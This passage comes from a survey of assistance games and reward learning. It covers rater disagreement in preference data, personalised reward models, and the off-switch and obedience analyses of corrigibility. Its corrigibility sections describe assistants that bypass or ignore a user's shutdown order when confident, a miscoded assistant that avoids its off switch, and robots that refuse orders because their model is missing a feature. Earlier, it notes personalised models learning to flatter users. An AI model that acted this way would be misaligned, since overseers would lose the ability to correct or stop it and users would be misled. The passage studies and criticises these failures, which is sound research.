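Before testing with people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their best assistant, AssistanceZero, with two trained more like language models. The first predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, much like a code-completion tool. The second started from that model and then learned to imitate the expert human helper. A simulated piKL builder working alone took an average of 245 block actions to build a house. The first assistant reduced this to 240, the second to 241 and AssistanceZero to 179.

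In a study that followed, sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated the expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied between participants because people build a house faster when they have built it before. Participants did not know which assistant they were working with.

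People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert, with margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5. Participants were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

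This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to help real people by training with simulated ones, even when the simulation is based on only five people. The evidence on how much a bad user model hurts performance is weaker. No participant worked with an assistant trained with a near-rational builder, so the ranking of the eight models comes only from simulation. The experimenters also gave participants a fixed plan. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through, which this assistant never encountered in training.

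Simulated users can mislead in other ways too. The simulated user in REVOIR's tests was stricter than human readers, and a Lunar Lander copilot trained with a slow simulated pilot could not help a different pilot.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the same approach to chatbots. A language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. They hope this would remove some of the assistant's incentive to deceive and encourage it to ask questions. The language model's idea of a person would also become the user model. If simulated users always know what they want and answer questions clearly, the assistant may learn to trust answers that real people give carelessly. Testing the assistant with another simulated user from the same language model probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

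## When people disagree in preference data, is it noise?

Developers usually teach a chatbot what people want by collecting comparisons from many raters and training one reward model on all of them. Most of the assistants in earlier sections modelled one person. A reward model has to fit many raters with one set of scores, even though they often disagree.

A rater reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into the probability that a rater picks A, using the formula from the commuter example with β set to 1 and the scores in place of the two roads' values.

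Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the raters picked A, and the model is free to give any scores, the best fit is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50–50 split gives a score difference of 0, a 70–30 split gives 0.85, and a 99–1 split gives 4.6. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for who picked what. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the difference between the scores. A difference of 0.85, which predicts that A is chosen about 70% of the time, could mean that everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or that 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B.

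### Seventy people against thirty

Suppose 70% of users prefer A by 1 unit, the other 30% prefer B by 10, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 70% of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores it 0.85 higher. But B is worth more on average, by

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3

More raters won't correct this, because the split stays at 70–30. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, A would be better on average by 0.4, and the comparisons would look exactly the same. (If people chose with some noise, as in the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, A's share would fall to 51%, because people with weak preferences slip more often. The pooled model would still put A first.)

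Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what mistakes they made.

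Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

Average value isn't obviously the right target either. Maximizing it means treating a unit of value to one person as equal to a unit to another, and it lets a small group with extreme preferences overrule everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be quite dangerous.

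### An election among answers

The pooled model follows the majority when there are two answers, but can go against the majority when there are more. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
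| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose most people prefer answer A to answer B, but B has the higher average win rate because it always beats a third answer, C, while A sometimes loses to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores. A model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons would therefore put B first. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, the model would have put A first.

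The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to like C better than B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. Paid raters probably don't care enough to do this, but people who rate a product they rely on might.

Some disagreements fit no set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit these splits, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's by the same amount, which is impossible. A pooled model fits these preferences best when it scores all three answers equally.

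*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model can face more of these cycles when it represents the answers in more detail, because a crude model that can't tell two answers apart doesn't rank them. In experiments on synthetic data and three real data sets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### When disagreement is just label noise

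Developers commonly handle disagreement as label noise. They take a majority vote among the raters for each comparison, or discard the comparisons on which raters disagree most. A designer can also build an error rate into the model. If raters click the wrong answer with probability ε, the share who pick A should be

(1 − ε) × P(A) + ε × (1 − P(A))

so training fits P(A) to the choices people meant to make. With ε at 5%, a 90–10 split implies that 94% of raters really preferred A, and the score difference rises from 2.2 to 2.8.

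All of this works well if the errors are independent. Suppose everyone prefers A, but each rater has a 30% chance of misreading an answer and picking B. The majority of five raters is then wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 2% of the time.

Now suppose that the 30% are a group of people who really prefer B. A method designed to remove mistakes then does the most damage when it works as intended, because it removes their preference. Adding raters makes the majority vote a more reliable record of what the majority wants, but leaves no trace of the minority. Correcting for a 5% error rate increases A's lead in the scores from 0.85 to 0.96. Correcting for a 30% error rate treats every vote for B as a mistake, which implies that everyone prefers A.

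*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticises current practice but gives a reasonable account of when the noise assumption holds. Disagreement is mostly random error when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. The researchers think many rating tasks meet these conditions, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

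The assumption can also be harmless when people have different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by their average value if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, meaning that the deviations from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution, with a mild restriction on its shape. This condition fails when some answers divide people more than others, which makes pooling unsafe. The example of 70 against 30 is such a case if A is worth the same to everyone, because all the variation is then in B.

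### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters disagree in two collections of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They released the individual ratings, whereas earlier versions had only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

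They then analysed samples of these disagreements by hand. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
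| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row looks much like label noise, and even there raters may have noticed the same error but differed in how much they cared about it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences.

The frequencies support this but don't prove it. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A difference in length between two answers may also explain why raters split, but we would have to ask the same raters again to learn whether they would make the same choices.

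Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models recognise contested pairs. A network trained on all the MultiPref votes had score differences about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, although in theory a model that learns from every rater's vote should give contested answers similar scores. The network was less decisive on both kinds of pair than one trained on majority votes. On new pairs where raters agreed, it gave its higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the majority-vote network.

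Language models used as automatic judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. A judge like this can penalise an assistant for asking what the user meant. On WildBench, a benchmark with an automatic judge, the researchers found six ambiguous prompts where one chatbot had asked for clarification. Its reply lost in five of them. A developer who selects models by such scores could end up with an assistant that no longer asks clarifying questions.

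### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. In both, the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it doesn't disappear as the data grow.

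They tested this in 2023 on a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the criterion as input, so it is hidden context. The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

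| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row scores each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution. A harmful but very helpful answer has a high average, but it loses because its low-end score is very poor. When the same model scored answers by their averages, it did worse than the standard model, so the improvement comes from using the low-end score, not from modelling the distribution alone. The experiment measured only which answers the reward models preferred, and didn't use them to train a chatbot.

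Distributional models are also better at detecting ordinary disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where chance is 0.5. On MultiPref, four standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A mean-and-spread model in the style of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55, but it picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, picked the preferred answer 66% of the time, as often as the best standard model. It scored 0.62 at detecting disagreement, which is better than the other models but still weak.

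One reason may be that comparisons contain little information about the spread. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, much as choices alone can't separate β from the strength of a preference. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so this scale could vary from prompt to prompt, which would make it hard to tell which prompts are the most divisive.

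To solve this, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer they label individually, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With the bars at 0 and 2, if 84% of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. They report that their method consistently beat the alternatives on four real data sets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on how well those systems represent human disagreement.

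### A hidden parameter for each user

A spread in an answer's scores shows that people disagree about it, but a chatbot talking to one person needs an estimate of what that person prefers. Latent-user reward models represent each user's preferences with a latent parameter. Training them requires a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, which is easy to keep when each rater judges a batch.

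Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a short list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. A second network, the reward model, scores answers using a z drawn from this distribution. Training adjusts both networks so that z helps predict the user's other choices, with a penalty for distributions too far from a starting distribution shared by all users. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder can estimate their z without either network being retrained. This is the same kind of belief update as in the cursor example, except that the networks have learned both the hidden parameter and the rule for inferring it.

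Poddar and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In one data set, one user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With a small language model, GPT-2, the pooled reward model predicted 49.8% of choices and the latent-user model 74.7%. With the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 47.2% and 76.4%. With four types of user, the gain was smaller, from 53.5% to 61.5%. They compare the setup to a survey in which a user answers two to eight questions.

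These gains are close to a best case, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. When two users disagree about every remaining pair, a pooled model can hardly do better than chance. In a toy data set about pets, the latent-user model was ahead by 37 percentage points on contested pairs alone, but by only 5 when the data also included pairs on which users agreed.

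Reward factorisation gives the hidden parameter a simpler form. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build each user's reward from a set of base functions that everyone shares:

r(answer) = λ₁ × φ₁(answer) + λ₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

Each φ scores the answer in a different respect, and the λs are the user's own weights on those scores. Suppose φ₁ measures detail and φ₂ measures warmth. One answer scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, and another scores 0 and 2. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 values the answers at 2.5 and 1, and picks the first 82% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A user with weights of −0.5 and 1 values them at 0 and 2, and picks the first 12% of the time.

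The method learns the base functions from users' choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. It starts with a table of these choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A standard matrix technique splits the table into user weights and answer scores, and further training adjusts both to fit the choices better. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights. It shows the user the pair of answers for which its prediction is least certain, updates the weights based on the user's choice, and repeats.

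This takes 10 to 20 questions per user, though in simulations five were enough to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That is encouraging for so few questions, but a comparison with default answers doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from fitting each person and how much came from changes anyone would have liked.

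*LoRe* (2025), which also builds rewards from a shared basis, includes a harder comparison using PRISM, a data set of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The models learned from 643 users and then adapted to another 643. LoRe performed best. Poddar and colleagues' method performed poorly with so many users, and extra examples from a new user helped it little because its estimate of z hardly changed. LoRe's own developers ran the test, but the result is plausible because sorting people into two or four types is easier for an encoder than distinguishing among hundreds of real people.

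### When the user prefers to be flattered

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalising rewards because pooling preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled data gives everyone direct answers. A user who prefers caveats and is also in the minority on length, formality and technical level gets a model that suits them on none of the four.

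But a reward model that fits each user will also fit those who want to be told they are right. Suppose users show a chatbot their business plans, and 90% prefer an answer that points out the flaws while 10% prefer praise. The pooled model scores the honest answer 2.2 higher, so every user is told about the flaws. A latent-user model can identify the other 10% from a few ratings and score praise higher for them. Even without an explicit user parameter, a chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to give harmful encouragement only to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it.

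Those users' high ratings for praise could again reflect either a preference or a mistake. Some may enjoy praise even though they know it is flattery. Others may rate the flattering answer highly because they believe it, like the rater who preferred the log without an error message. Both groups give the same ratings, so a better estimate of z doesn't help tell them apart.

Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and the entrenchment of a user's current values among the dangers of personalisation, and proposes personalising only within limits that apply to everyone. A developer might personalise length and tone but score accuracy and safety the same way for all users. Many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were about length and format, so this would keep much of the benefit of personalisation.

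Learned base functions make it harder for a developer to personalise warmth without also personalising how much the assistant agrees with the user. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the split into weights and base functions isn't unique, because one can mix the functions together and adjust the weights to give the same predictions. Training may therefore not produce separate functions for warmth and agreement, and someone has to define the difference if the developer wants to personalise only warmth.

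### Asking the same person twice

Before choosing between these methods, a developer needs to know what kind of disagreement the data contain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that ordinary comparison data can't reveal this, however much of it is collected. If anonymous raters have to pick one of two answers, a 50–50 split could come from raters who all choose at random, from two camps with fixed opposite views, or from raters who have no preference but pick at random because the form doesn't include that option. The first case calls for averaging, the second for personal reward models, and the third for a better question.

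Two changes to the form would. One is to ask some raters the same question again, and the other is to let them abstain.

| What is behind the 50–50 split | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their earlier answer | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions pick out the fixed camps, and abstention picks out the ties. To measure lasting disagreement in mixed cases, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Each rater has an average answer m, and τ is the variance of m across raters. Saravanan and colleagues show that

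(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within raters) = τ/2

Suppose half the raters pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. If A scores +1 and the alternative scores −1, the two groups average +0.6 and −0.6, so τ is 0.36. Two raters chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, while a single rater asked twice gives different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The difference is 18 percentage points, or 0.18, which is half of τ.

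The identity holds only if a rater's lasting views are the only link between their first and second answers. Someone who remembers what they clicked may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random choices look like lasting views. Waiting several weeks before asking again would help, although some people will have changed their minds by then.

So far, the researchers have tested the theory only on data simulated from its own assumptions. They simulated 512 ordinary labels per question and added up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 ratings with an option to abstain. With the ordinary labels alone, choosing between averaging, personalising and asking was little better than guessing. The choice was reliably correct only when they added both the repeated pairs and the ratings that allowed abstention.

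These are large numbers for one question, since MultiPref has four raters per pair. A formal guarantee of the right choice with 95% confidence would take far more, about 9,000 repeated pairs for a single question with the levels of disagreement in that simulation. But the identity also holds on average across questions. A developer who asked one rater twice and another rater once about each of several thousand pairs could estimate how much of the disagreement in the whole data set is lasting, though not which questions cause it. This would be cheap and would test Zhang and colleagues' conclusion directly.

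Some evidence suggests that forced choices hide ties. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 people in Malaysia accept or reject each of three answers separately. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. In one example, the date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

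The 79% figure shows that picking a single winner would have discarded many answers that people were happy with, but not that these extra acceptable answers reflect coexisting cultural perspectives, as Chua and colleagues believe. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for the cultural explanation.

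### Answers with no preference behind them

Some raters may have no view to report. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that on some political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and replied to be cooperative. Citing this study, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate, and that developers should check for it before they decide how to combine the ratings.

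Researchers tested how much inconsistent raters matter in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing pure noise should leave the averages roughly unchanged, so the shift suggests that these raters lean in a particular direction.

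That doesn't make the new verdicts correct. Narrow majorities can flip when any raters drop out, and people who find a question difficult may answer inconsistently because they see both sides. Removing them would leave the verdict to those with the firmest opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from, and they would discard answers only where there is no sign of a preference.

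Averaging doesn't remove choices that reflect no preference if they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose nobody prefers either of two answers, A and B, but 70% of people pick whichever comes first, and A always comes first. The data then show a 70–30 split, and the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, just as it did for the users with real preferences. Swapping the order would expose this, but repeating the question in the same order might not, since some people may always click on the first option.

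Consistency checks cannot detect some other problems. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters choosing the more "helpful" answer, where one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater would answer consistently week after week, so under the repeat test they would look like two camps with lasting differences. Yet they might agree completely if they rated information and support separately.

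## How does the model of the person affect whether the assistant accepts correction?

However it learned what people want, an assistant will sometimes be about to do the wrong thing, and someone will tell it to stop. The assistant has to interpret that instruction, like any other human behaviour, and will carry on if it dismisses the instruction as noise.

Even without a survival instinct, an assistant can have a reason to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other goal.

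### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the problem with a single decision. The assistant is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The action is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The assistant aims to benefit the person but doesn't know U.

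Suppose an email assistant is considering deleting every message more than five years old. It gives a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to the user and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the assistant waits, and the user never makes mistakes, the deletion happens only when it is a good idea:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4 because, as with asking a question, the person's reply can change what happens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

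Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × (−10) × p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only if p is below 0.4, so the assistant bypasses a user who it thinks is right less than 40% of the time.

An assistant with an absorbed user treats a press of the switch as a random event, unrelated to whether its action is good. It therefore never has a positive reason to wait, since waiting only adds a chance of being stopped from doing something useful. Suppose it expects the action to be worth 2, and its records show that people press the switch 30% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the value of acting.

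### Confidence and error rates

The assistant's confidence matters as much as its opinion of the user:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless user | Waiting pays if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – |

With these payoffs, the assistant waits only if it thinks the user is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. If the assistant is certain it is right, it gains nothing by waiting for a user who never makes mistakes, and it does worse by waiting for a user who sometimes does.

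Sometimes we don't want the assistant to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Whether the assistant waits for the person's decision also depends on the form of noise assumed in their choices. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person with β = 1 makes a mistake worth 10 units only about once in 22,000 decisions, so the assistant waits unless it is almost certain. With β = 0.1, the error rate is 27%, and the assistant stops waiting once it is more than 73% sure.

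For an assistant whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess, and E[π′] is how steeply, on average, the chance of approval rises with U. The first term is what the assistant gains because people are more likely to approve when U is higher, and the second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random.

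Keeping σ² artificially high makes the assistant more willing to accept correction but less useful. If the evidence justifies 95% confidence and the user errs 10% of the time, an assistant held at 60% confidence waits and scores 8.5, when acting would have scored 9. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss grew when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because it also had to know which one to propose.

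### How far to obey an imperfect person

The off-switch game has one decision, but people usually give an assistant many instructions, and it can learn from all of them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. They measure its obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its autonomy advantage (how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys).

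If the robot's model is right, the optimal robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it learns the person's preferences from their orders and eventually follows only the orders that serve those preferences. When the person's orders are worse, the robot can eventually improve more on blind obedience, but it learns more slowly because those orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

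In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) also argue that a machine that always obeys may be neither useful nor safe. They add that machines can be wrong too, so people shouldn't have to accept every refusal.

Refusals go wrong most easily when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant books hotels and knows only about price and distance from the centre. It finds three:

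| Hotel | Price | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 3 km |
| B | £150 | 2 km |
| C | £200 | 1 km |

The user wants a quiet hotel and orders the assistant to book hotel B, but the assistant compares hotels A, B and C only on price and distance. Whatever weights it gives those two features, B scores exactly halfway between A and C, so it can never beat both. The assistant concludes that the order was a mistake and books another hotel. Milli and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that a robot may refuse even the first order it receives.

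In their simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, because a more flexible model can explain more orders, but they eventually reached the maximum advantage. So it is much safer to include too many features than too few. Hadfield-Menell adds in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that a robot with an incomplete model never entirely stops making such mistakes, however many orders it receives.

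Whether a robot accepts correction also depends on how it infers preferences. It can keep a probability distribution over possible preferences, or act on the single set that makes the orders so far most probable. Only keeping the distribution is optimal when the model is right. But a robot that acts on a single set obeys the first order whenever any preferences in its model would justify it, and a wrong β doesn't change its actions.

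Milli and colleagues use this tendency to obey first orders as a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have obeyed each order if it had seen no others. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying from then on. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. It also seems better than discarding puzzling input, as the robot arm with a low β did. The simulated people chose according to the Boltzmann formula, though, so the test hasn't been tried on people with systematic biases.

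Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. The deletion example partly supports this advice. At 60% confidence, waiting for a user whose decisions turn out to be no better than a coin toss loses 1, while bypassing a faultless user loses 4. At 95% confidence, waiting loses 4.5 and bypassing loses 0.5, so the advice depends on designers suspecting that the assistant's confidence is unjustified.

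### When the error is in the assistant

That suspicion is the main reason to have an off switch. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and they want this to hold even when its designers have made mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about preferences doesn't provide this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

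In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about what the person wants, but the risky action looks better either way, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of all cases, the assistant takes the risky action when it is really worth −50. This produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the other cases could gain.

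Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. If the designers hard-code obedience to that order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the assistant down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty assistant will avoid the situations in which the order works if it can.

Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a correct assistant shut down and do nothing useful. The second gives the assistant exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the assistant's reward, but if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, perhaps because the assistant can reuse the switch's parts, the assistant avoids it.

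One reply is that the assistant should allow for the designers' mistakes. Suppose it knew that there was a 10% chance of a sign error and that people order a shutdown by accident at most 1% of the time. In this game, the only good reason to order a shutdown is that the action is really worth −50. The order would raise the probability of that from 5% to at least 84%, and the assistant would obey.

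Carey answers that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally infeasible. He gives an example that would defeat the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the assistant can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. During the trial, it watches the person choose the good action and believes it has predicted every choice perfectly. It therefore passes its own test, and from then on it always performs the bad action.

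He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The assistant must also have no reason to remove it, and he thinks such a system is feasible within the same framework. This seems right to me as engineering advice, and it would be easy to follow because a designer can include both the module and uncertainty about the person's preferences without either making the other worse.

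*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later listed conditions under which an assistant of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the assistant knows everything the person has observed. Few real users and assistants would meet both.

### When the assistant has finished learning

A second objection applies even without a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an assistant unsure of its goal can learn the goal by observing people, and then pursue it without them. This may be a better option than letting them shut it down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group, MIRI, which raised the objection, and Russell's group at Berkeley.

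In the deletion example, suppose the question comes up every month and the user errs 10% of the time. The first month, the assistant waits and the user approves. The approval multiplies the odds that deletion is good by nine, from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, a probability of 93%. The next month, acting is worth 8.6 and waiting 8.3, so an assistant that judges each month separately deletes without asking. If the user then shouts "stop", the odds fall back to 1.5:1, but acting is still worth 2, so the assistant keeps deleting.

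Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The assistant in their game can learn only from the person's decision, and they note that an assistant with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

People who want an off switch want it in case the assistant has learned their preferences incorrectly. The usual defence of ignoring correction is that an assistant ought to ignore someone's mistakes if it has correctly learned what they want, which is true but doesn't cover this case.

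Another defence is that behaviour can't fully determine preferences, so the assistant will always have some doubt. But doubt gives it a reason to wait only if the user's decision would help to resolve it. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to always choose what they want or always choose the opposite. Waiting is worth 6 in the first case and −4 in the second, an average of 1, so the assistant acts. The defence works better for new situations and changing tastes, where the user still knows things that the assistant doesn't.

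### Letting one action settle it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) partly answer both objections in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They change how the assistant interprets the person's actions, so that even a very confident assistant can change its mind.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. There are two possible final shapes: the side shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, and the mixed shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the side shape, but the robot gives it a prior probability of only b.

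The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is simply building reasons that someone who wants the side shape would always do this, while someone who wants the mixed shape would do it half the time. Its new belief in the side shape is

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

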